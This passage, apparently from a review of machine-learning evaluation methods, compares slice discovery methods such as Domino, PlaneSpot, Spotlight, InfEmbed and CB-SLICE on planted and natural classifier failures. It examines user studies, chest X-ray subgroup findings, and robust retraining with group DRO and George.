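On real images, a returned group that matches no planted slice may be noise or a real failure that the benchmark did not plant. For this reason, Plumb and colleagues did not calculate a false discovery rate on COCO. Konforti and colleagues treat unmatched groups as previously unknown failures and assess them only by inspection. This gives a method credit for new discoveries but makes it hard to tell how many of the groups are noise.

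GESD, the benchmark in *GH-ESD*, uses natural failures but keeps only those that fit a described kind. Its developers ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on more than 12,000 photographs. Three researchers studied the errors and described 42 kinds of failure, 21 for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors fitted each description. The developers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers wherever an object fitted none of the descriptions.

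This last step removes the unlisted failures from the data, so they cannot count against a method. It also prevents any method from discovering a failure that the three researchers overlooked. The benchmark is still a useful measure of how well a method reproduces expert judgement about real errors.

Two slices can also come from the same weakness in a classifier, so the number of slices may exceed the number of faults. In *HiBug2*, repairing a model on one slice also improved its performance on other slices that shared some of its attributes. A developer whose method finds only one of these slices may therefore already know most of what matters.

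Plumb and colleagues also propose a test that does not depend on planted slices. A person describes a returned group in words, and the researchers then collect new images that fit the description and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. If accuracy were low on the new images too, the method would get credit for finding a failure that nobody planted. The test takes a lot of work, though, and it can't show how many failures the method missed.

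## How many planted slices the methods find, and which they miss

Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino in 2022 and reported that it identified 36% of the 1,235 planted slices in their benchmark, which means it missed about 790. No earlier method identified more than 23%.

A slice counts as identified if some returned group's precision exceeds the threshold $\beta$, but Eyuboglu and colleagues do not say which $\beta$ they used for the 36%. The choice matters because a group with six slice members among its ten top-ranked images passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.8. The 36% is therefore more useful for comparing Domino with other methods than for estimating how often Domino works.

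The figure also combines results for very different kinds of failure. Domino's mixture model reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639 on rare and noisy slices of natural images, while George, the next best method, reached about 0.31 with the same embeddings. On correlation slices, Domino did worse than a baseline that splits the data by confusion-matrix cell. That baseline also did well on correlation slices in chest X-rays and EEGs. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong.

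This makes the headline result somewhat less impressive, because 706 of the 1,235 slices (57%) are correlation slices, for which the baseline to beat is a table that any developer can produce in a minute.

Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, whichever embedding Domino used and whether the classifier was trained or simulated. Weak slices, such as those where the label and the incidental feature were only slightly correlated, were also hard to find. An accuracy gap of just over ten points was enough for a slice to qualify for the benchmark. If a slice makes up 5% of the data and the classifier gets 16% of it wrong, compared with 5% of everything else, only about one error in seven belongs to the slice. This leaves little signal for a method that looks for concentrations of errors.

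### Synthetic images and photographs

Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on the synthetic images of SpotCheck, then on photographs from COCO and OpenImages. They measured these discovery rates:

| Method | SpotCheck | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| *Precision required of a group* | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
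| *Share of the slice to cover* | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Every method did worse on photographs, even though the precision threshold was lower (0.5 instead of 0.8). With the lower threshold, a group that merges slices can still count as finding them. If a group consists of two planted slices of equal size, half its members belong to each, so it counts as finding both slices at 0.5 and neither at 0.8. The drop in performance on photographs is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

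PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck, COCO and OpenImages, but its lead is reasonably clear only on SpotCheck. On COCO, the rates for PlaneSpot and Domino each have a standard error of 0.05, so the 0.10 gap between them could be partly luck. On OpenImages, where each planted slice was a single kind of bird, the top three methods were within 0.05 of each other.

The false discovery rates on SpotCheck are very low, at 0.02 for PlaneSpot, 0.03 for Barlow, 0.07 for Domino and 0.09 for Spotlight, but the way they were calculated favours the methods. Each method could return ten groups for a classifier with at most three planted slices. Plumb and colleagues counted false groups only as far down each list as was needed to reach the method's discovery rate, to avoid penalising the methods for a limit that was deliberately set too high. A user with a real classifier doesn't know where to stop reading,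 and may go through all ten groups.

### What makes a slice hard to find

On SpotCheck, every method's discovery rate fell as the number of planted slices rose from one to three. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that a method finds, so it would stay the same if the method found each slice with the same probability regardless of the others. The fall means that the slices interfere with each other.

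The most likely cause is that a method merges two slices into one group. It can then miss both slices, and the group itself counts as a false discovery. That would also explain why false discovery rates rose with the number of slices.

Discovery rates generally fell on COCO too, among classifiers whose slices were all broad, such as "zebras". Domino beat PlaneSpot when there was one such slice but lost to it when there were several. Most earlier evaluations, including Domino's, had used one planted slice per classifier. Plumb and colleagues warn that such tests may give overly optimistic results, and a real classifier probably has more than one weakness.

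PlaneSpot, Domino and Barlow covered fewer of the narrower SpotCheck slices, defined by seven features, than of those defined by five. Spotlight did not show this drop, but on COCO all four methods had more trouble with narrow slices such as "elephants with people" than with broad ones.

Narrow slices on SpotCheck are also small, so it is hard to tell whether narrowness itself causes the misses. Domino's poor results on rare slices suggest that size matters on its own, since many of those slices were ordinary ImageNet subclasses that a single word can name.

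All four methods were less likely to find a slice if its definition included the square's position in the upper or lower half of the image. One possible reason is that the classifiers, which use a standard network called ResNet-18, average their features over the whole image just before the final layer, which blurs information about position. Some of that information must survive, though, because the classifiers failed on the slices defined by position and not on their mirror images.

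Merged groups held between 33% and 57% of the images in the slices that each method missed. Cutting the data more finely could reduce merging, but it could also split one real failure into several groups. Plumb and colleagues looked at a classifier that was less confident about cups when there was no dining table in the photograph. On their map, these cups included distinct groups in bathrooms, in living rooms or bedrooms, and in sports stadiums. If a method returned each group separately, the user would have to notice that they all lacked a dining table.

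The groups may not share a cause. Plumb and colleagues point out that a cup in a stadium takes up little of the picture, so shrinking the image to the classifier's input size may leave only a few pixels of the cup. The missing table may not be what causes the errors.

A setting that suits one size of slice can work badly for another, and Spotlight's minimum weight is the clearest example. Suppose Spotlight searches 1,000 images with a minimum of 4%, or a total weight of 40. No image can have a weight above 1, so the spotlight must include at least 40 images. If the slice has only 16, at least 24 of the images come from outside it, and the spotlight's precision is at most 40%. If the minimum is very low, a spotlight may cover only a fraction of a large slice, and the method can return only ten spotlights.

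This explains how two settings could tie at a discovery rate of 0.88 while finding different slices. A developer who suspects failures of several sizes would do better to run Spotlight at several settings than to look for a single best setting, though this produces more groups to read.

### InfEmbed's later results

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed, which groups errors by the training examples that influenced them, with Domino on Domino's own benchmark. They measured precision-at-10 with trained classifiers only, because a simulated classifier has no parameters from which to compute influence:

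| Data | Cause of the failure | Tests | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Rare subgroup | 177 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Natural images | Spurious correlation | 520 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Natural images | Noisy labels | 287 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Rare subgroup | 15 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | Spurious correlation | 176 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays | Noisy labels | 30 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
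| EEG | Rare subgroup | 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| EEG | Spurious correlation | 10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| EEG | Noisy labels | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The average, weighted by the number of tests, rises from about 0.51 to 0.61. The biggest improvement in any row is 0.25, on rare subgroups in natural images.

InfEmbed's gain on rare subgroups is a little surprising, because it relies on the classifier's internals, and Domino did poorly on these subgroups when it used the classifier's own activations. But InfEmbed uses gradients of the loss, sometimes from layers before the last, and the gradients may preserve distinctions that the final activations have lost.

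Wang and colleagues also state that InfEmbed beat Domino in 1,219 of the 1,235 tests, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. In a test with one planted slice, precision-at-10 changes in steps of 0.1, so a method that won nearly every time should usually lead by at least that much. On correlation slices in chest X-rays, InfEmbed's average lead is 0.02. InfEmbed's slices also scored better on coherence, but coherence was measured by the k-means objective, which InfEmbed is built to minimise.

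On SpotCheck, InfEmbed has a reported discovery rate of 0.91 and a false discovery rate of 0.15, which means about one in seven of the groups it returns is a false alarm. PlaneSpot's reported rates are 0.85 and 0.07. The comparison is shaky, but it suggests that InfEmbed finds more of the planted slices and also raises more false alarms.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with images that varied in four features. The original images varied in six to eight, and each slice was defined by five to seven. Even a slice defined by all four features contains about one image in 16, so the new slices were probably broader and easier to find. Yet the rates Wang and colleagues list for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those Plumb and colleagues had published, which suggests that they took them from the original, harder version. Their figures for PlaneSpot differ from the published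 ones, a discovery rate of 0.88 and a false discovery rate of 0.02. Against the published figures, InfEmbed's lead in discovery shrinks to 0.03, and its false discovery rate is several times higher than PlaneSpot's.

Even the 0.15 is uncertain, because the measure of spread printed beside it, 0.62, is too large to be the standard error of a rate between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues also replaced InfEmbed's k-means clustering with other algorithms, and obtained discovery rates of 0.92 with DBSCAN and 0.89 with spectral clustering. InfEmbed's performance on these images evidently depends more on the embeddings than on the clustering algorithm.

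### CB-SLICE and the 2026 comparison

In the most recent broad comparison, Konforti and colleagues (2026) tested CB-SLICE against five other methods on four datasets, each with two known failing groups. In Waterbirds, these were waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's sex, they were men with blond hair and women with heavy make-up. MetaShift's photographs show cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, so the failing groups were cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the digit-addition task, they were pairs of ones that lacked the usual red colour and pairs of twos, which were rare.

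Konforti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck models that CB-SLICE requires in two ways: sequentially, with the concept predictor first and the label predictor afterwards, and jointly, with both at once. They ran the other methods on these models and on ordinary networks. The table gives precision-at-10, averaged over five training runs, with the sequential result before the joint one:

| Dataset | Domino, ordinary | George, ordinary | HiBug2, ordinary | Spotlight, ordinary | K-means, ordinary | Domino, concept-based | CB-SLICE, concept-based |
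|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.70, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.95, 1.00 |

Domino's scores of 0.44 to 0.75 are the relevant ones for a developer with an ordinary network. Domino still had the highest score on three of the four datasets four years after it was published, though it led HiBug2 by only 0.01 on CelebA. Spotlight scored between 0.00 and 0.25.

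CB-SLICE's scores of 0.78 to 1.00 are much higher, and on the same concept-based models only George matched it, with 0.83 on the sequentially trained MetaShift model. But CB-SLICE had a large advantage because its concept labels included the attributes that define the planted slices: the background in Waterbirds, blond hair and heavy make-up in CelebA, indoors and outdoors in MetaShift, and the digits and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. It had to identify which labelled concepts mattered, whereas Domino had to find the group without those labels.

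Much older methods are serious competitors when the data has labels like these. CelebA labels 39 attributes besides sex, each marked present or absent, so a program would have to check only 78 single conditions among the men, one of which is blond hair. SliceLine or DivExplorer could check them all almost instantly. Konforti and colleagues did not compare CB-SLICE with a search over the recorded attributes, so their results don't show how much it adds to such a search.

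CB-SLICE also clusters only the misclassified images, which Konforti and colleagues think probably explains its advantage. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images are in a planted slice, and a classifier gets 40% of the slice and 2% of the rest wrong. The slice then makes up 2% of the images but 29% of the errors. Ten errors picked at random would include about three members of the slice, which is better than most of the scores for Spotlight and k-means. Running k-means on the errors alone would have shown how much of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only errors and how much comes from the concepts.

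### Why the rankings change

Spotlight's results vary the most. It came second on SpotCheck with 0.79, but scored only 0.14 on COCO and 0.56 on OpenImages, and it found almost nothing in the 2026 comparison. Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers planted the failures.

On SpotCheck, the classifier was wrong on nearly every image in a slice and right on about 99% of the others. If a slice holds 3% of the images, it contains about three-quarters of all the errors, so searching for high loss finds the slice almost directly. In the 2026 datasets, however, the classifiers got many members of the failing groups right, including about 80% of the landbirds on water. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone is not enough to distinguish one kind of failure from another.

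Spotlight's better result on OpenImages may come partly from the scoring. A method that returns small pieces of a large slice gains most when it has to cover only 30% of the slice instead of 50%. Spotlight's settings may also have hurt its results on photographs. Plumb and colleagues tuned every method on synthetic images and acknowledge that the settings were probably not the best for real data, and Spotlight is sensitive to one of its settings, the minimum weight.

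Domino, by contrast, was well behind Spotlight on SpotCheck but well ahead of it on COCO. The cause is clearer here, because Plumb and colleagues found that Domino matched Spotlight on SpotCheck when it used the classifier's activations instead of CLIP embeddings. The gap on SpotCheck's synthetic images was therefore weak evidence of which method groups errors better.

A method's score can also depend on the classifier's base network. Konforti and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test with a different standard network, DenseNet-121, as the base. On the sequentially trained concept-based model, Domino's precision-at-10 fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while HiBug2's rose from 0.20 to 0.39. CB-SLICE's score hardly changed.

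Which method ranks higher can depend on the measure, even when the methods' output is the same. On ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.53 on precision-at-10 and HiBug2 scored 0.25. When Konforti and colleagues counted all the images in the matched group, HiBug2 scored 25% and Domino 5%. The ranking also reversed on CelebA, but by smaller margins. Domino led 0.61 to 0.60 on the top ten, and HiBug2 led 58% to 49% on the whole group. Domino's output would therefore be more useful for looking at a few examples, and HiBug2's for retraining on the whole group.

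Domino, PlaneSpot, InfEmbed and CB-SLICE each had the best overall result in its own developers' study, as did MCSD, the nearest-neighbour method that Yu and colleagues tested on part of Domino's benchmark. This needn't involve bad faith, since people who develop a method know how to tune it and tend to choose tests that feature the problem they set out to solve. But each method's best score comes from the people with the most reason to want it high, so someone choosing among the methods should expect worse results than those reported.

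## Whether discovered slices lead people to true conclusions

Benchmarks score a slice discovery method on the examples it returns, but a developer usually acts on a conclusion about a whole category of examples. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) imagine a company that looks through a discovered slice and concludes that its self-driving cars miss stop signs in snow. The company might send drivers to photograph snowy roads, or delay its launch in cold regions. If the model does as well in snow as elsewhere, this effort achieves nothing, and retraining on the new photographs could make the model worse on other groups.

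### How a selected group misleads

The classifier described earlier, which is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people, would misclassify 20 out of 200 such photographs. Someone who sees only those 20 errors may conclude that it always fails on zebras with people, although it is right on the other 180. If it is also 90% accurate on zebras without people, the presence of people makes no difference to its accuracy.

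Even if the method also returns ten correct predictions, accuracy in the group is only 33%, which is still 57 points too low. Plumb and colleagues point out that this happens because these methods try to return images with a high error rate, so the images they pick can be unrepresentative of others like them.

The 20 errors may still have a cause of their own, such as people standing in front of the zebras. In that case, "zebras mostly hidden behind people" would correctly describe the failure, and "zebras with people" would be too broad.

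Chance adds another bias. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review "double dipping", or using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. They simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. When they picked the largest of many measurements that did not really differ, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. When they clustered data that had no real clusters and measured the difference between two of the groups, the interval contained the true value 37% of the time. Both figures were about 90% when the real differences were strong. This bias should therefore have little effect on the evidence for a severe failure, but a mild one may be a product of the search.

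The usual remedy is to find the groups on one part of the data and measure accuracy on the other. This removes the bias due to chance but may not solve the zebra problem. If a method uses labels and predictions to decide which new photographs belong to the group, it will collect misclassified zebras again, and accuracy will look just as low.

### What people concluded from real slices

Johnson and colleagues tested how often people draw correct conclusions from slices. They compared PlaneSpot, which the same four researchers had developed, with Domino and a baseline that showed random errors. The model was a standard network that they had trained to recognise objects in COCO photographs, with no planted failures. Each method returned four slices for each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), making 60 slices in total. Every photograph in a slice contained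 the object, so every error was an object the model had missed.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, along with the model's accuracy on those images and on the whole class. They described one group of images on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the images that matched the description. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 descriptions.

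To check a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing which method had prompted the description or how the model had done on the images. They then compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images that best matched "a photo of" the object. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching images. They dropped 44 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching images for each, which left 136 to test.

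Of these, 70 (51%) were correct. CLIP tends to select clear, typical photographs. For example, the model recognised 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's selection but only 58% of all the broccoli. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways. One compared the matching images with the whole class. The other did the same, but ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone.

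| Share of descriptions that were correct | Main check | Compared with whole class | Whole class and different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. Domino was significantly better than random errors each time, while PlaneSpot never was. But the overall share of correct descriptions ranges from 37% to 68%, so the study is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how often people are right.

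Students who saw random errors were still right roughly a third of the time in the main check, so some of Domino's 73% reflects what people can work out from any sample of errors.

The comparison may also favour Domino, which finds its slices in CLIP's embedding space, because the researchers used CLIP to choose which photographs to look at when they checked the descriptions. The matching photographs came from the same pool the methods had searched, so errors a student had seen could count towards confirming that student's description.

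The samples were also small. With 15 matching images, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 12 points. A group with a true gap of exactly 20 points would pass the check only about half the time.

Slices from Domino and PlaneSpot did seem more coherent than random errors. Students found them easier to describe and marked about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of fitting images did not predict whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06, where 0 means no relationship). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two methods.

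We would expect this from the zebra example, where all 20 errors fit the description "zebras with people" but the description is wrong about the classifier. This also means that when researchers judge their own methods by whether the top images share a theme, as many have, they aren't measuring whether the theme describes a failure.

Students often disagreed about what a slice showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed from each other.

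Some of this disagreement comes from a strict definition of equivalence, under which two descriptions had to match exactly the same images. "Children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" would count as different. However, two people compared the descriptions, and Johnson and colleagues treated a pair as equivalent if either person thought it was, which would lower the measured disagreement.

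The study had only 15 participants, all students, and covered only one model and five kinds of object. A radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise a pattern that students would miss, or interpret it differently. The significance tests also seem to treat the descriptions as independent, although three came from each slice and 12 from each student. With only 20 slices per method, the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

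Later evaluations have not always checked whether users' conclusions were true. *HiBug2* (2025) includes a user study in which four practitioners compared it with its predecessor, HiBug. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, including how useful its slices were for debugging. Their preference doesn't show that they reached true conclusions about the classifier.

### Turning a description into a test

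A developer can check a conclusion by measuring the model's accuracy on new examples that fit the slice's description, a test that Plumb and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. The developer first has to turn the description into a rule that another person could apply, then apply it to every available example that wasn't used to find the slice, including those the model got right.

Writing the rule can take some thought. One student described a slice as "a photo of people feeding a giraffe". Johnson and colleagues decided that at least one person had to be in the picture and that either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. A description such as "stop signs far away from the camera" would need a distance cutoff before anyone could apply it consistently.

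Applying the rule by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, which does it for text. In their example, a developer sees a toxicity classifier flag a few harmless comments about Muslims and suspects a wider problem. A search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss relevant comments that use neither word. SemSlicer turns the topic into a yes/no question, and GPT-4 answers it for eight sample comments. Flan-T5, a smaller and cheaper model, then labels the whole dataset using these answers as examples.

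Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer in 2024 on 26 groups from four datasets that already recorded which examples belonged to each group. The best fully automatic version averaged an F1 score of 0.716. When one of the researchers wrote descriptions and edited the questions, the average rose to 0.759. Automatic labelling of 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 per group, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

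The individual scores behind these averages vary widely. The automatic version scored 0.97 on Amazon reviews of books but only 0.30 on online comments that mentioned men. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the original labels. Yang and colleagues read 40 supposed false matches from four of the worst groups and judged that 24 did belong to their group.

Labelling mistakes usually make a failure look milder. If a model is 60% accurate on a group and 90% accurate on everything else, and 30% of the examples labelled as members don't belong, the measured accuracy will be about

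$$0.7\times 60\%+0.3\times 90\%=69\% .$$

The real gap of 30 points then looks like 21. Similarly, for comments about gay people in one dataset, the classifier's accuracy was 82.8% on the true group and 87.8% on SemSlicer's version of it, compared with 93.5% overall, so the measured gap was only about half of the real one.

SemSlicer was still accurate enough to find all seven groups on which the models did significantly worse than average. It also wrongly flagged one group, comments about gay people in a different dataset. True accuracy on that group was 70.6%, slightly above average, but accuracy on the comments SemSlicer assigned to it was 63.8%. The formula assumes that wrongly labelled examples are no harder than average, but these were probably harder.

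All 26 groups had short names such as "price" or "Christian", which are simpler than many of the descriptions people write for slices. A user may also find that their description doesn't express what they meant. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words such as "she". After reading them, the researcher realised they were actually interested in power imbalances between people, and asked for those instead.

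Some newer methods include part of this check. *GH-ESD* compares each written hypothesis with both errors and correctly detected objects. Repantis and colleagues use held-out examples to recheck candidate error patterns in a language model's answers.

Other tools let a person propose and test descriptions from the start. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2023), users explored possible failures with suggestions from GPT-3, and the groups they found had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by Domino. But a high failure rate can result from how the images were selected. Johnson and colleagues observe that most such tools retrieve images similar to those that already support the user's idea, and recommend also searching for counterexamples.

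### Discovered groups in chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret discovered groups even when researchers measure them on fresh data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues used 223,228 chest X-rays and planted no failures. They trained a classifier to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, then ran a simplified version of Domino on 22,263 validation images. This version used CLIP embeddings and the classifier's predictions but not the true labels, so a hospital could also apply it to patients without a confirmed diagnosis.

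The method found 15 groups. Bissoto and colleagues assigned 22,281 separate test images to these groups and measured the classifier's accuracy on each. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. When they grouped the same images by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94. Here are the results for the whole test set and five of the discovered groups:

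| Group | Common characteristics | Accuracy | Enlarged hearts detected | Other images correctly cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | – | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers, X-rays taken from behind | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
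| A0 | Men, high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A7 | X-rays taken from behind, otherwise unexplained | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Much of the range in accuracy could come from prevalence, the share of patients in a group who have the condition. It varied from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups. The classifier detects fewer than half of the enlarged hearts but clears 94% of the other images, so it makes more mistakes wherever enlarged hearts are common. If it did equally well on both kinds of image in every group, its accuracy would still be

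$$0.08\times 0.47+0.92\times 0.94=0.90$$

in the group with the lowest prevalence, and

$$0.61\times 0.47+0.39\times 0.94=0.65$$

in the group with the highest. That is most of the observed range. Prevalence varied only from 10% to 24% across the groups defined by recorded attributes, which helps to explain why their accuracies were closer together.

Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence plays a role but argue that it cannot explain all the differences between groups. The share of enlarged hearts detected does not depend directly on how common they are, yet it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 groups. After a Bonferroni correction, this share differed significantly from that in the rest of the data in seven groups, and the share of images without enlarged hearts that were correctly cleared did so in ten.

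This argument is weak because the method uses the classifier's predictions to form the groups. If nearly all of a group's predictions are positive, nearly every enlarged heart in it will be classified correctly and nearly every other image will be a false positive, whatever the patients have in common. AUC depends less on the classification threshold, and it differed significantly in only one group, A5. Nearly all the scores in A5 were high, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower AUC by itself.

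A5 may therefore not be a distinct group of patients. Nearly all of the classifier's predictions in A5 were positive, so its accuracy there, 0.61, is roughly the share of those predictions that were right. The figures for the whole test set imply that about 58% of all its positive predictions were right. By this measure, the classifier's positive predictions were about as reliable in A5, the worst group found, as they were overall.

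*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported an even more striking result for skin lesions. In one discovered group, the classifier was only 5% accurate. The group contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so the classifier must have labelled at least 680 of the benign ones malignant. This group too may mainly be a collection of positive predictions, since the method weighted predictions five times as heavily for skin lesions as for X-rays.

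To check that the method could find real groups, Bissoto and colleagues added two artefacts to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common on images of enlarged hearts. The method separated all four combinations of the artefacts and showed the differences in accuracy between them. But the artefacts, like other planted failures, were designed to have a large effect.

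For the unmodified X-rays, they compared the recorded attributes of patients inside and outside each group. Group membership was most strongly associated with how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side. Several groups had no full explanation. Two groups with support devices had similar descriptions, but the classifier detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

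Some proposed uses repeat the zebra mistake. The classifier detected only 10% of enlarged hearts in group A0, which Bissoto and colleagues associate with men who have a high body mass index. It detected 17% in another group, which they found with a medical version of CLIP and associate with older patients. They suggest flagging patients with these characteristics for a doctor to assess. But in their breakdown by recorded attributes, the classifier detected 45% of enlarged hearts in patients over 60, 47% in those with a body mass index above 40, and 48% in men, compared with 47% in all patients. Age, high body mass index and being male therefore each make little difference on their own, though being male and having a high body mass index might matter in combination.

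Bissoto and colleagues also suggest flagging a new patient when the method itself assigns the X-ray to a group on which the classifier has low accuracy. The test results support this use better, because the tests measured accuracy on new images that the method had assigned in the same way. This use also doesn't require anyone to know what the patients in a group have in common.

They came closest to testing a description with A10, where they had noticed many pacemakers and suspected that the classifier relied on them. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. On the pacemaker cases, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on images with enlarged hearts and its accuracy on other images) was 70.0%, about the same as on the whole test set. Retraining with A10 as a labelled group raised it to 73.2%, but with so few images, the gain could be due to chance.

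## Training more robust models on discovered groups

A developer who has found a failing group can try to repair the classifier. Multiaccuracy does this by correcting an existing model's predictions. Most later methods instead infer groups from a first model's behaviour, then train a second model to perform better on its worst group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. These methods do not require anyone to describe the groups in words, so a misleading description cannot affect the repair.

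Researchers usually test these methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA's hair-colour task. Both datasets have a rare group in which a spurious correlation doesn't hold. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA show blond men.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss that standard training minimises with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

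$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\; L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid \text{group } g\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and shifts the weights gradually. In simplified form, each update is

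$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The model then takes a training step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_gL_g$.

Suppose one group has 95% of the data and a loss of 0.1, and another has 5% and a loss of 2.0. The average loss is 0.195, and standard training gives the small group 5% of the weight. Group DRO starts by giving each group 50%. With $\eta=0.5$, the small group's weight rises to 72% after one update and 87% after a second if the losses stay the same. If training then brings the losses to 0.4 on the large group and 0.3 on the small one, the average loss doubles, but the worst group's loss falls from 2.0 to 0.4, and the weights begin to move back towards the large group.

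This objective can fail when a large network memorises the training data. With ordinary settings on CelebA, standard training and group DRO both reached almost perfect training accuracy in every group, so group DRO had no worst group left to improve. Both were 41.1% accurate on the worst group in the test data. Group DRO did much better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly. When they stopped training early, its worst-group test accuracy rose to 88.3%, while standard training reached only 25.0%.

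Small groups are still easier to memorise than large ones, so they also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### George

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. George, which Sohoni and colleagues first circulated in 2020 and revised in 2022, uses clusters in place of these labels. It trains an ordinary classifier, takes the activations from its second-to-last layer, reduces their dimensionality with UMAP, and clusters each class separately.

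Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that these were often the groups with the most errors. George therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the spurious ones. Both steps use the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest. George then trains a new classifier by group DRO, with the clusters as groups, and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

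George raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA, so George closed about a quarter of the gap. It closed more of the gap on a digit task from which Sohoni and colleagues had removed most of the 8s, where it raised accuracy from 93.9% to 95.7% and training with the true groups reached 96.8%. Across their four datasets, George cut the worst group's error rate by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for training with the true groups.

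The paper also claims a gain of up to 22 percentage points, which comes from Waterbirds. George reached 83.3% and standard training 60.7% when Sohoni and colleagues selected both models using validation data in which the rare groups were more common than in the training data. George needed no group labels, but a developer would need validation data like this.

The clusters can also reveal serious problems in a classifier. The standard CelebA classifier was only 56.7% accurate on its worst cluster, far below its overall accuracy. Even this understated the problem, since accuracy on blond men was 40.3%.

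### Using errors to infer the groups

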